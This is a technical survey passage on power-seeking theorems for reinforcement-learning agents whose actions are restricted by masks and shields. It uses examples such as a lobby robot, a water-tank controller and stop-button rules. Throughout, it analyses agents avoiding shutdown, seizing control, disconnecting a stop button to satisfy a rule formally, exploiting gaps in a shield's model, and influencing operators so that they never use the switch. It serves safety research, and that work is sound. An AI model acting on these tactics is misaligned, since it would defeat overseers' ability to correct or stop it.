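In these theorems, a decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if n permutations do this and their results stay within the set of parameters under consideration. No two of these permutations may produce the same parameter, even when they start from different parameters. Each parameter that favours A then has n partners of its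 own that favour B, so in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

This makes the earlier results quantitative. If an agent can reach 999 end states besides shutdown, then at most one in a thousand reward functions in any orbit make shutdown the only average-optimal end state.

To show how many procedures qualify, Turner and Tadepalli simplify *Pac-Man* to three outcomes: immediate death, an apple and a cherry. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible orders. The table gives the probability that the player survives. Each column covers two of the six orders.

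| Decision procedure | Death has utility 10 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose with probability proportional to e^utility | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Choose at random among utilities of at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three procedures favour survival in four orders and death in two. The last favours survival in two orders and is neutral in the other four. Even an agent that minimises its utility tends to stay alive, because death is the worst of the three outcomes in only a third of the orders. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency holds for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

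The agent also has to choose between outcomes rather than individual actions. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by going down. A procedure that rewards single actions tends to choose one of the other four, because there are more of them. A procedure that chooses between final outcomes tends to go down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a final outcome at random to driving to a random destination, and pressing buttons at random to turning the steering wheel at random.

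They use the same game, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, to examine learning algorithms. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room. If the agent can finish 1,000 steps on whichever screen has the highest reward, the theorem applies, with n equal to the number of screens possible outside the room divided by the number possible inside, rounded down. This n is large because far more screens are possible outside.

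A real algorithm cannot search through every sequence of 1,000 actions. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider agents trained with a fixed reward for each item they hold at the end. Suppose the algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, where it can find a sword. Every item has a positive reward, and no two rewards are equal. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two rewards then makes it leave, so the algorithm is retargetable. (An agent that could collect both items would leave in either case.)

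DQN, an early algorithm that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so it isn't retargetable towards outcomes beyond that room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable towards outcomes throughout the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce power-seeking agents. Their support is a partly informal argument about one game, but the reasoning is plausible because people want algorithms that can learn many tasks, and such algorithms have to respond to changes in the reward.

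Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the theorem to the goals an agent might have learned from its training rewards. Under several simplifying assumptions, they showed that the agent would tend to avoid shutdown in new situations.

All of these theorems take the list of available actions as given, so they can also apply to the restricted MDP that remains after a mask removes the forbidden actions.

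## Do optimal policies still keep options open once forbidden actions are gone?

Optimal policies still keep options open in many cases. A prohibition removes some of the agent's options, and the power-seeking theorems then apply to the remaining ones. If one permitted action leads to more of the remaining options than another, optimal policies for most reward functions may still favour it.

A common argument for prohibitions starts from the concern that we may know an advanced AI system will pursue its goals effectively without knowing what those goals are. *Absolutist AI* (2023) therefore recommends absolute constraints, so that there are some means the system will refuse to use whatever its goals are. The power-seeking theorems also concern agents with unknown goals, and they help predict which permitted means such an agent would use instead.

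No published theorem seems to address power-seeking in shielded agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists four papers with power-seeking theorems, published between 2016 and 2023, none of which deals with shields. But a theorem about shielded agents follows from two published results.

### Combining the two results

Alshiekh and colleagues show that an environment with a preemptive shield is itself an MDP. Each of its states pairs an environment state with a shield state, and the allowed actions keep their transition probabilities.

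Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for every finite MDP with certain symmetries. The proofs don't depend on whether an action is missing because of a wall or a shield, so a theorem also applies to shielded agents if the restricted MDP meets its conditions. For example, if a shielded agent can reach a terminal shutdown state and at least two other end states, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

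Removing actions can change whether the conditions hold, so one has to check them on the restricted MDP. In the building with the closet and the hall, the hall door was the better choice for most reward functions because it also gave access to the office. If a rule forbids entering the office, each door leads to only one room, and neither is the better choice for most reward functions.

The conclusion applies to policies that are optimal among the permitted ones, the kind an agent trained with its mask would ideally learn. It doesn't directly cover safety filters in continuous control, because the theorems require finitely many states and actions, but an engineer could apply it to an approximation that divides positions and speeds into small cells.

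### Unequal lists of actions

Turner and colleagues define an MDP with a single list of actions, all of them available in every state. Once a shield removes some actions, the list differs from state to state. We can restore a single list by giving each removed action the same effect as one still allowed in that state. In the storeroom, for example, choosing the laboratory door would now take the robot into the corridor. The robot could already go there, so its possible visit distributions, and therefore its POWER and best achievable return, are the same as if the laboratory door were missing from the list.

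Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if they have the same transition probabilities there. The conditions of Proposition 6.9 allow for equivalent actions, and a post-posed shield with a fixed substitute for each situation produces an MDP with such actions, so the argument covers both kinds of shield.

Copying an allowed action requires each state to have at least one. A shield computed from the winning region always leaves one in every state of that region. Outside the region, the choice of action doesn't matter, because an agent that starts inside never gets there. A hand-written mask may leave some reachable state with no allowed action, and then the restricted MDP isn't well defined until someone specifies what happens there.

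### Shields with memory

If a rule concerns only the current state, as on the icy path, the shield needs no memory and the restricted MDP can keep the original states. Otherwise, each of its states pairs an original state with a state of the shield's memory, and the theorems permute rewards among these pairs. Some of the resulting reward functions depend on the shield's memory, which designers rarely want. In the water tank, for example, a level of 50 litres might earn a reward of 10 if the valve has been closed for one second and 0 if it has been closed for two.

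Including such rewards can change the result. Suppose a robot in a lobby can enter an office, where it can settle at either of two desks, or switch itself off for good with either of two switches. A rule requires the shield to record which switch the robot used. If we count pairs of the robot's condition and the shield's record, there are two end states with the robot off and two with it in the office, so neither is favoured. If the reward depends only on the robot's condition, the two "off" states count as one outcome. The office then contains the best of the three outcomes for two thirds of the ways to assign them three different rewards. A shield that recorded every action the agent ever took could create many more "off" states.

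The later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli avoids this problem because it can be limited to a chosen set of parameters, here the reward functions that depend only on the environment's state. For these rewards, the long-run average depends only on the share of time spent in each environment state. One can therefore add up these shares over the shield's memory states and count outcomes in the environment, as with the desks and the switches.

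A rule that depends on past steps can also stop a state from being an end state. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. It could otherwise stand there forever, but the rule limits it to two steps out of three. The grid has four bombs, so the rule removes four end states, though the robot can still step on and off a bomb repeatedly.

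### Removing actions never raises POWER

At any given state, removing actions either lowers the agent's POWER or leaves it unchanged. Let Π be the set of all policies and Π′ the set of policies that never use a forbidden action. Every policy in Π′ is also in Π, so for every reward function R and every state s,

max over π in Π′ of V^π(s, γ) ≤ max over π in Π of V^π(s, γ),

where V^π(s, γ) is the expected return of policy π from state s. To get POWER, one subtracts R(s) from both sides, averages over reward functions and multiplies by the positive number (1 − γ)/γ. None of these steps reverses the inequality, so

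POWER′(s, γ) ≤ POWER(s, γ),

where POWER′ is the value in the restricted MDP.

Both sides of the inequality must use the same discount rate and the same distribution over reward functions. The inequality also holds for a shield with memory, as long as the rewards don't depend on that memory. A shielded agent may base its choices on what the shield has recorded about the past, but this can't raise its best expected return in an ordinary MDP, because the current state contains everything relevant.

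Forbidding actions lowers POWER at a state only if, for a set of reward functions with positive probability, every optimal policy from that state uses a forbidden action. POWER stays the same if the agent can't reach any state where the rule applies, or if the forbidden action has an equivalent that is still allowed.

Success conditioning trains a policy repeatedly on its own successful attempts, so it can never bring back an action whose initial probability was zero. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the best value such a policy could reach as the maximum over policies that use only the remaining actions. Under one assumption, this value is the unique solution of the usual equations for an optimal policy, with the maximum in each state taken over the remaining actions. The paper proves that success conditioning converges to this value. A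 policy that starts without an action can therefore end up solving the same restricted problem as a policy with a mask.

The inequality compares each state's POWER before and after the ban. It doesn't show whether the difference in POWER between two states grows or shrinks, and that difference determines which action seeks more power. It also doesn't show which action is optimal. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post, has a version of the earlier example in which the state with more POWER is usually a detour. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which offers a third career and still allows college afterwards. Under the same assumptions as before, trade school has a POWER of about 3/4 and college about 2/3, but going straight to college is best two thirds of the time.

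If a rule forbids going to college after trade school, the POWER of trade school falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The POWER of college stays at 2/3, so it is now the higher of the two. But the best first step stays the same for practically every reward function, because nobody who wanted a college career would have gone to trade school first. A ban can therefore change which option has more POWER without changing what optimal agents do.

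### An example with nine outcomes

Suppose a robot in a lobby has three choices, none of which it can undo. It can switch itself off, enter an office and settle at one of two desks, or seize control of the building and settle on one of six ways of running it. Each of the nine possible end states has a reward drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the robot doesn't discount the future.

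Each end state has the highest reward with probability 1/9. Switching off is therefore best with probability 1/9, the office with probability 2/9 and control with probability 6/9. The POWER of the lobby is 9/10, the average of the highest of nine draws.

If a mask removes the action "seize control", three end states remain. Switching off is best with probability 1/3, and entering the office is best with probability 2/3. The lobby's POWER falls to 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

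The ban has made switching off three times as likely to be optimal. Control was optimal for 6/9 of reward functions before the ban. Switching off was the second-best option for a third of these (2/9 of the total), and the office was second-best for the rest (4/9). But the office is still twice as likely to be optimal as switching off, as it was before the ban. The POWER of these two options hasn't changed, at 2/3 for the office and 1/2 for being off.

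These proportions don't depend on the uniform distribution. If a reward function gives every state a different reward and we permute those rewards in every possible way, each of the three permitted end states has the highest reward of the three equally often, so choosing the office is again optimal in two thirds of cases. With ties, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still guarantees that, among the reward functions produced by permuting any given one, at least twice as many favour the office over switching off as the reverse.

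The proportions do depend on how the engineer divides the world into states. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a blog post that states an informal version of this theorem, points out that only the ratio between the numbers of outcomes matters. If every end state in the example were really two, switching off would still be best one time in nine before the ban. But if the engineer described only control in finer detail and counted twelve outcomes there instead of six, the figure would fall to one in fifteen. After the ban it would be one in three with either description, since the outcomes under control are gone. (The author later added a note calling the post correct but practically irrelevant to alignment.)

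The ban removes the outcome that would probably worry a designer most, but leaves a tendency to avoid being switched off. According to Thorstad, that tendency would support predictions of catastrophe if agents came to see fully disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. In the example, the robot can stay on by sitting at a desk, so it doesn't need to control the building to avoid shutdown. Its reward may still give it other reasons to seek control.

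### Banning an action or banning a state

Now suppose the office has a door to the control room, and the mask doesn't forbid using it. From the control room, the robot can settle on any of the same six ways of running the building. The mask still blocks "seize control", but the robot can reach all nine end states again, so switching off is best with probability only 1/9, and the lobby's POWER is back at 9/10.

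Entering the office is now much more likely to be optimal. The probability is 8/9, because the office leads to every outcome except being off. The office's POWER has also risen, from 2/3 to 8/9. A designer who watched only for the forbidden action would see the robot obey its rule and very often enter the office.

This happens because the mask removes an action by name, while the theorems depend only on where actions lead. In the extreme case where a permitted action is equivalent to the forbidden one, the ban changes neither POWER nor the outcomes the agent can reach. Software agents often have such alternatives. For example, an agent forbidden to call a payment tool might still be allowed to run code that makes the same payment.

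A shield can instead enforce a rule about the state, such as "the robot is never in control of the building", written G ¬control. The deletion procedure then removes every action that might lead to the robot being in control. In the lobby it removes "seize control", and in the office it removes the door to the control room. The two desks remain, and switching off is again best with probability 1/3.

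The shield can keep the robot out of the control room only if its model includes the door. Suppose the engineer worked from old plans, which show a cupboard where the door now is. The shield allows the robot to open the cupboard because, according to the model, it can do no harm there. If the robot finds the control room during training, it can learn to go there whenever the reward makes that worthwhile. Its arrival contradicts the model and puts the game in the paradise state, where the shield no longer protects against anything.

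| Prohibition | Off is best | Office is best | Control is best | POWER of the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 9/10 |
| Mask on "seize control", no door | 1/3 | 2/3 | Not available | 3/4 |
| Mask on "seize control", door from the office | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 9/10 |
| Shield on "in control", door in the model | 1/3 | 2/3 | Not available | 3/4 |
| Shield on "in control", door missing from the model | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 9/10 |

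The columns refer to where the robot ends up, so a robot that passes through the office to the control room counts under control.

A ban on a state can also remove far more than the designer intended. Suppose that people in the office sometimes hand the robot the controls of the building, whatever it does. Once the robot has entered the office, no action is guaranteed to keep it from gaining control, so the deletion procedure removes the office as well. The shield enforces its rule correctly, but the only action left in the lobby is to switch off, so the robot can do no useful work and the lobby's POWER falls to 1/2.

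### When the tendency disappears

In that last case the robot has no choice, so its reward doesn't affect what it does. The same is true whenever all the permitted actions in each state are equivalent. Every reward function then leads to equivalent behavior, so there is no tendency to keep options open.

The tendency also disappears if the agent can choose between exactly two end states and no other long-run pattern could be best. If the rule in the lobby forbids control and one of the two desks, the robot can either switch off or settle at the other desk. Each option is best for the same number of reward functions in every orbit, a tie that Corollary 6.14 allows for.

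If rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution and there are m permitted end states besides shutdown, shutdown is best with probability 1/(m + 1). That probability is 1/9 for the unrestricted robot and 1/3 after the ban on control. To raise it to 1/2, the designer has to forbid seven of the original nine outcomes, leaving only shutdown and one alternative. Most robots would then fail to serve their purpose, since designers usually want a machine that can do several jobs.

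Two options can be equally likely to be optimal while each is more likely to be optimal than shutdown. If the lobby had a second office with two desks, optimal policies would not tend to prefer either office, but switching off would be best only one time in five.

Counting end states doesn't tell us how often switching off is optimal if a mask prevents the robot from staying in some of them. If a robot can switch off or enter one of two suites, each with two connected rooms and no way back out, and can stay in any room, there are five end states, and switching off is best with probability 1/5. If a mask removes the action "stay" in all four rooms, the robot has to walk back and forth, so in each suite it gets the average of the two rooms' rewards. A high reward in one room is then averaged with the other room's reward, while the robot still gets the full reward for being off. With uniform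 rewards, the probability that switching off is best rises to 23/60, or about 38%.

For some sets of rewards, the tendency reverses. There are 60 ways to assign the rewards 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0 to the "off" state and the four rooms, and switching off is best in 32 of them. For example, if "off" has the reward 7 and the 10 and the 9 are in different suites, the robot can average at most 5 by staying on. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply here because it requires at least one end state besides shutdown, and the mask has removed all the others.

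### Experiments with related methods

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on shielded agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The list includes no shielded agents.

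Researchers who build shields usually measure safety and task performance. Pranger and Könighofer recorded whether agents reached a goal without sliding into lava or being caught. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) block sequences of actions that are unlikely to finish safely. In simulated city navigation, their agents were considerably safer during training than agents with a shield that looked only one step ahead, and did the task equally well. These results don't show whether the agents favoured states with more options.

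The closest experiment uses penalties and changes to the policy instead of a shield. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on ten text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels the available choices for harm and for gains in power. The power score adds up effects on physical energy, money, well-being and social influence, and an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

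| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged choices | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, then steered with half the weight on a classifier | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Controlled entirely by the classifier | 11.9 | 87.9 |

The agent trained with a penalty gained much less power than the one trained only for points, and earned only slightly fewer points. But the penalty applied to power-seeking choices as well as to immoral and harmful ones, so the comparison can't show what a ban on harmful acts alone would do. The classifiers in the last two rows were also trained to recognise the kinds of power being measured. The agents in those rows played little or no better than chance, which probably accounts for part of their low scores.

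Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents away from one kind of behaviour at a time and looked at how the others changed. Power-seeking tended to fall along with killing, physical harm and stealing. In these games, discouraging certain harmful acts may therefore also remove opportunities to gain power, much as the ban on seizing control did in the lobby. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing and power-seeking. The researchers suggest that agents in these games can often commit a milder violation in place of a serious one, such as deceiving someone instead of killing them.

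These agents could still choose the discouraged actions, and each was trained to score points in a particular game. A direct test of the argument about shields would remove the forbidden actions before training. It would also train agents on many different rewards, since the theorems make predictions about most reward functions, not about any particular one.

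## Which prohibitions weaken the incentive to gain power, and which strengthen it?

A prohibition's effect on power-seeking depends on which end states it makes unreachable. The ban on seizing control weakened the incentive in the lobby because it removed most of the outcomes in which the robot stays on. Other rules mostly remove modest outcomes, and some remove the outcomes in which the robot is switched off.

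### Counting the end states that a rule removes

Suppose a warehouse robot can settle in any of six end states. In the three quiet states, it switches itself off, parks in a storeroom or waits at a charging point. In the three active states, it runs the warehouse, each time in a different way. If the rewards for the six states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution and the robot doesn't discount the future, each state has a 1/6 probability of being the best, so the best state is as likely to be active as quiet.

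The manager now forbids the robot from parking in the storeroom or staying at the charging point, because people need the space. This leaves one quiet state, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of running the warehouse.

| Rule | Quiet states left | Active states left | Chance that an active state is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Ban on two ways of running the warehouse | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
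| Ban on the storeroom and the charging point | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Ban on the storeroom and one way of running the warehouse | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

If a rule removes x of the q quiet states and y of the a active states, the odds in favour of an active state change from a : q to (a − y) : (q − x). The odds rise whenever the rule removes a larger share of the quiet states than of the active ones (x/q > y/a). Banning an entrance to the active states removes all of them if it is the only entrance, and none if there are several.

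The ban on idling also lowers the robot's POWER at the start, from 6/7 to 4/5. But suppose the quiet states lie behind one door and the active states behind another. Before the ban, POWER is 3/4 behind both doors. The ban lowers it to 1/2 behind the quiet door and leaves it unchanged behind the active one. A rule can therefore reduce an agent's options and still create an incentive to seek power.

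### Rules that require the agent to survive

Models often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. In such a model, a shield that literally enforced the rule "never do anything that cannot be undone" would stop the agent from switching itself off, even though the rule sounds cautious.

Rules that don't refer to the agent can have the same effect. Suppose a water tank must never run dry, and its controller can switch itself off for good, leaving the valve closed. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, so a tank holding 50 litres could be empty in 50 seconds. If the controller left the valve open instead, the tank could overflow. The deletion procedure therefore removes the off state, and the shield blocks the switch-off action at every water level. In *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues require the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out, so losing the submarine by running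 out of oxygen breaks the rule.

The power-seeking theorems describe only a tendency, but a shield for the tank rule keeps the controller on under every reward function, even those for which switching off would otherwise be best.

If someone else can switch the agent off, the shield can force the agent to resist. Suppose an operator needs two steps to stop the controller at a panel, and the controller can lock the panel before the operator finishes. In the safety game, the operator is part of the opponent. Once the operator starts the shutdown, locking the panel is the only action certain to keep the tank from running dry, so the shield removes every other action. If the controller could not lock the panel, the winning region would be empty and no shield would exist, so the engineer would at least learn of the conflict.

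The outcome depends on how the engineer labels the off state. An LTL rule applies to an infinite sequence, so the model has to specify what is true at every step after shutdown. If the model keeps tracking the water level, the shield forbids switching off. The engineer could change the rule to G(off ∨ level > 0), where ∨ means "or". The shield then allows the controller to switch off at any level, but it no longer protects the tank afterwards. The engineer could instead install a mechanical float valve that keeps the level within limits while the controller is off, and include the valve in the model. The off state then satisfies the original rule without an exception.

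The float valve costs money, but it is the only one of these options that both protects the tank and lets people turn the controller off. For a rule such as "the robot's battery is never empty", a new label is probably enough, because a parked robot with a flat battery usually does no harm.

### Rules about stop requests

A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown might write G(request → X off), which means that whenever someone requests a stop, the robot is off at the next step. A shield can enforce this rule, and will keep the robot out of any state where a request might come and the robot couldn't stop in time. But the formula also holds if no request ever comes, so a robot can satisfy it by disconnecting its stop button.

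An optimal policy may well disconnect the button before anyone requests a stop. Suppose the robot's work is worth 10, being off is worth 0, and a person requests a stop half the time. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected return is 5. Disconnecting the button first delays the work by one step, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 9. In this example, disconnecting gives the higher return whenever the chance of a request is above 10%.

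*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five requirements that Soares and colleagues first proposed in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. The fifth is that the agent should otherwise pursue its task, which is the job of the reward rather than the shield. For each of the other four, the table gives a rule that a shield could enforce.

| Requirement | Possible rule | What the model has to label |
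|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | After a request, the robot is off at the next step | Requests and the off state |
| Do not prevent the request | The switch always works | Whether the switch works |
| Do not cause your own shutdown | The robot switches off only after a genuine request | Who or what caused the request |
| Build only successors that also accept shutdown | No unapproved program ever runs | Which programs are approved |

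Nayebi defines a switch as working in a state if waiting there and then receiving the reply "off" leads to shutdown. This definition suits a model, but "the switch always works" fails as an absolute rule if a power cut can break the switch, because the robot can't guarantee that there will be no power cut. Nayebi's multi-step definition avoids this problem by comparing each action's effect on human control with the effect of doing nothing.

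The third rule also has a drawback. The robot can't switch itself off, so a robot whose reward favours being off has to keep running until somebody asks it to stop.

Even with a working switch, the robot could prevent a request by falsely telling the operator that all is well. Nayebi therefore also requires every statement to be true, given the state and the agent's observations. To enforce this with a shield, the model would have to list the states in which each possible message is true. That is feasible for a fixed set of status reports, but much harder for a system that writes freely. The robot could also still mislead the operator by choosing which true statements to make.

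The rule about successors needs a list of approved programs because no general test exists. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

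People can also lose control gradually. Nayebi's model includes a running total of lost human control, from 0 to 1, and the designer decides how much each action adds. If a routine action adds 0.01, a hundred of them bring the total to 1, although none looks dangerous by itself. A shield could cap this total because it is part of the state, but the cap would protect people only as well as the designer's numbers reflect the real risks.

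Nayebi's own agent has no shield. It maximises a weighted sum of scores for deference, keeping the switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task, with weights that let the safety scores outweigh the task. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that this works exactly. The theorem for longer tasks requires certain margins between the weights to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is a bound on the reward per step and γ is the discount factor. The first of these margins is always below 2M, so the theorem can apply only if γ is below 1/2, meaning that the agent gives reward at the next step less than half the weight of reward now.

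*The Veto Variable* describes a way around all these rules. An agent can make itself indispensable, or influence the people who hold the switch, so that they never want to use it. The switch still works and nobody is harmed, so bans on breaking the switch or harming people don't prevent this. A rule against it would require the model to include a label for improper influence, which is much harder to define than a broken switch.

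### A cap on POWER

A designer could try to require that POWER never exceed some number, instead of listing forbidden ways to gain it. The table applies two such caps to the lobby example, which has two desks and six ways of running the building.

| State | POWER | Cap of 0.7 | Cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Office | 2/3 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Control | 6/7 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

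The cap of 0.7 does what the designer wants and removes only control. The cap of 0.6 also removes the office and with it all useful work. (Neither cap can apply to the lobby itself, where the robot starts with a POWER of 9/10.)

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result about capability. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, it can do better than the status quo. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

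The right cap may not exist, because POWER counts harmless options the same as dangerous ones. If the office had ten desks, its POWER would be 10/11, or about 0.91, while the POWER of control would stay at about 0.86. Any cap that let the robot into the office would also let it take control.

The ranking also depends on the reward distribution. Suppose the designer expects low rewards for running the building, and draws them from between 0 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1. The POWER of control then falls to 3/7, below that of being off. With two desks in the office, a cap of 0.6 would now forbid the office and allow control.

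A state's POWER, unlike an ordinary label, changes when the shield removes actions. If the office has a door to the control room, the office's POWER is 8/9, and a cap of 0.7 applied before anything is removed excludes both rooms. But if the shield removes the control room first and then recalculates, the office's POWER falls to 2/3, which is below the cap, and the robot can work there. The designer would have to specify which calculation to use. Both require a complete model, because the calculation would omit any door missing from the plans.

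Limiting increases in POWER instead of its level would avoid the problem with the lobby, but an agent can gain power in small steps. At γ = 0.99, a move that the agent can undo in one step changes POWER by at most 0.01, so a limit of 0.01 per step would never block such a move. A series of 36 such moves could be enough to raise POWER from 1/2 to 6/7.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a graded alternative called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It penalises the agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent receives

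R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor makes many other tasks harder, so the penalty is large.

The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so it counts gains as well as losses. If an agent is about to be shut down, avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

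Turner tested this in five small gridworlds, with λ = 0.67. The two AUP agents in the table had a perfect model of their world.

| What the agent should not do | Ordinary agent | AUP | AUP, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disable its off-switch | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed |
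| Stop a pallet that is on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

A version without a model also disabled the switch. In that gridworld, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 249, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore tiny. The agents with a model instead compared taking an action and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. Doing nothing throughout ends in shutdown, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

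The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting agents never reached the goal. A large enough task reward can also outweigh the penalty, as it can any fixed penalty.

Turner then tried AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and damage to unrelated green cells counted as a side effect. AUP needed only one auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without the AUP penalty.

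| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

When Turner raised the penalty high enough, the agent stopped moving. The SafeLife results measure damage to green cells rather than power. Only the off-switch gridworld tests whether AUP makes an agent accept shutdown, and Turner says the thesis offers no reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

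Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of λ. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjust λ as the agent works:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the loss at step t (in the simplest case, 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one), α is the tolerated rate of bad outcomes, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.95 and a good one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one. The long-run rate of bad outcomes provably doesn't exceed α, and in tests on software repair and the MACHIAVELLI games, the rates closely matched the targets. This method suits mistakes that people can notice and survive. If the bad outcome is that the agent takes control, people may be unable to raise λ afterwards.

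### Protecting people's options

AUP measures what the agent can do, which is only indirectly related to what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this objection and measure human power instead. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the discounted probability C(g) that the person would attain it, given how the robot behaves. The person's power in bits is

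I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options: two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits. When they combine the figures for several people, those with the least power count most.

Ignoring discounting, if people in the lobby example can choose among the six ways of running the building, their power is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the robot takes control and settles on one way, their power falls to 0. A rule that people must keep at least 2 bits would forbid this and allow the office, however many desks it has. But the measure depends on the robot's policy. If the robot took control, people would still have 2.6 bits for as long as it did what they asked.

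Heitzig and Potham use their measure as the robot's objective, not as a prohibition. They argue that this objective would lead the robot to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is closer to a shield because it first excludes actions that fail a test for harm to the protected party, then uses another objective to choose among the rest.

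Protecting human power can give a robot a reason to stay on. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which studies a similar objective, warns that such a system might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, and might manipulate what people believe. Suppose three of the six ways of running the building depend on the robot's help. Switching it off would reduce people's power to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a shield that enforced the 2-bit rule would forbid shutdown. The remedy, as with the float valve in the water tank, is to give people a way to manage without the robot.

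## Does a learning agent take the shield into account?

The power-seeking results for shielded agents apply to policies that are optimal in the restricted MDP, but a learning algorithm may converge to a different policy. If a shield keeps overriding an agent's choices, the agent might learn to plan around the shield or get past it, or it might go on making the same choices as if there were no shield. The outcome depends on what the algorithm optimises and what the program records after each override.

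### Chosen and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) introduces the modified-action MDP, in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. It extends the ordinary MDP with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, this probability is π(a | s). A mask sets it to zero for forbidden actions and rescales the rest.

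The function may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. It covers accidents too, such as when a robot damages a motor and can no longer move as it chooses.

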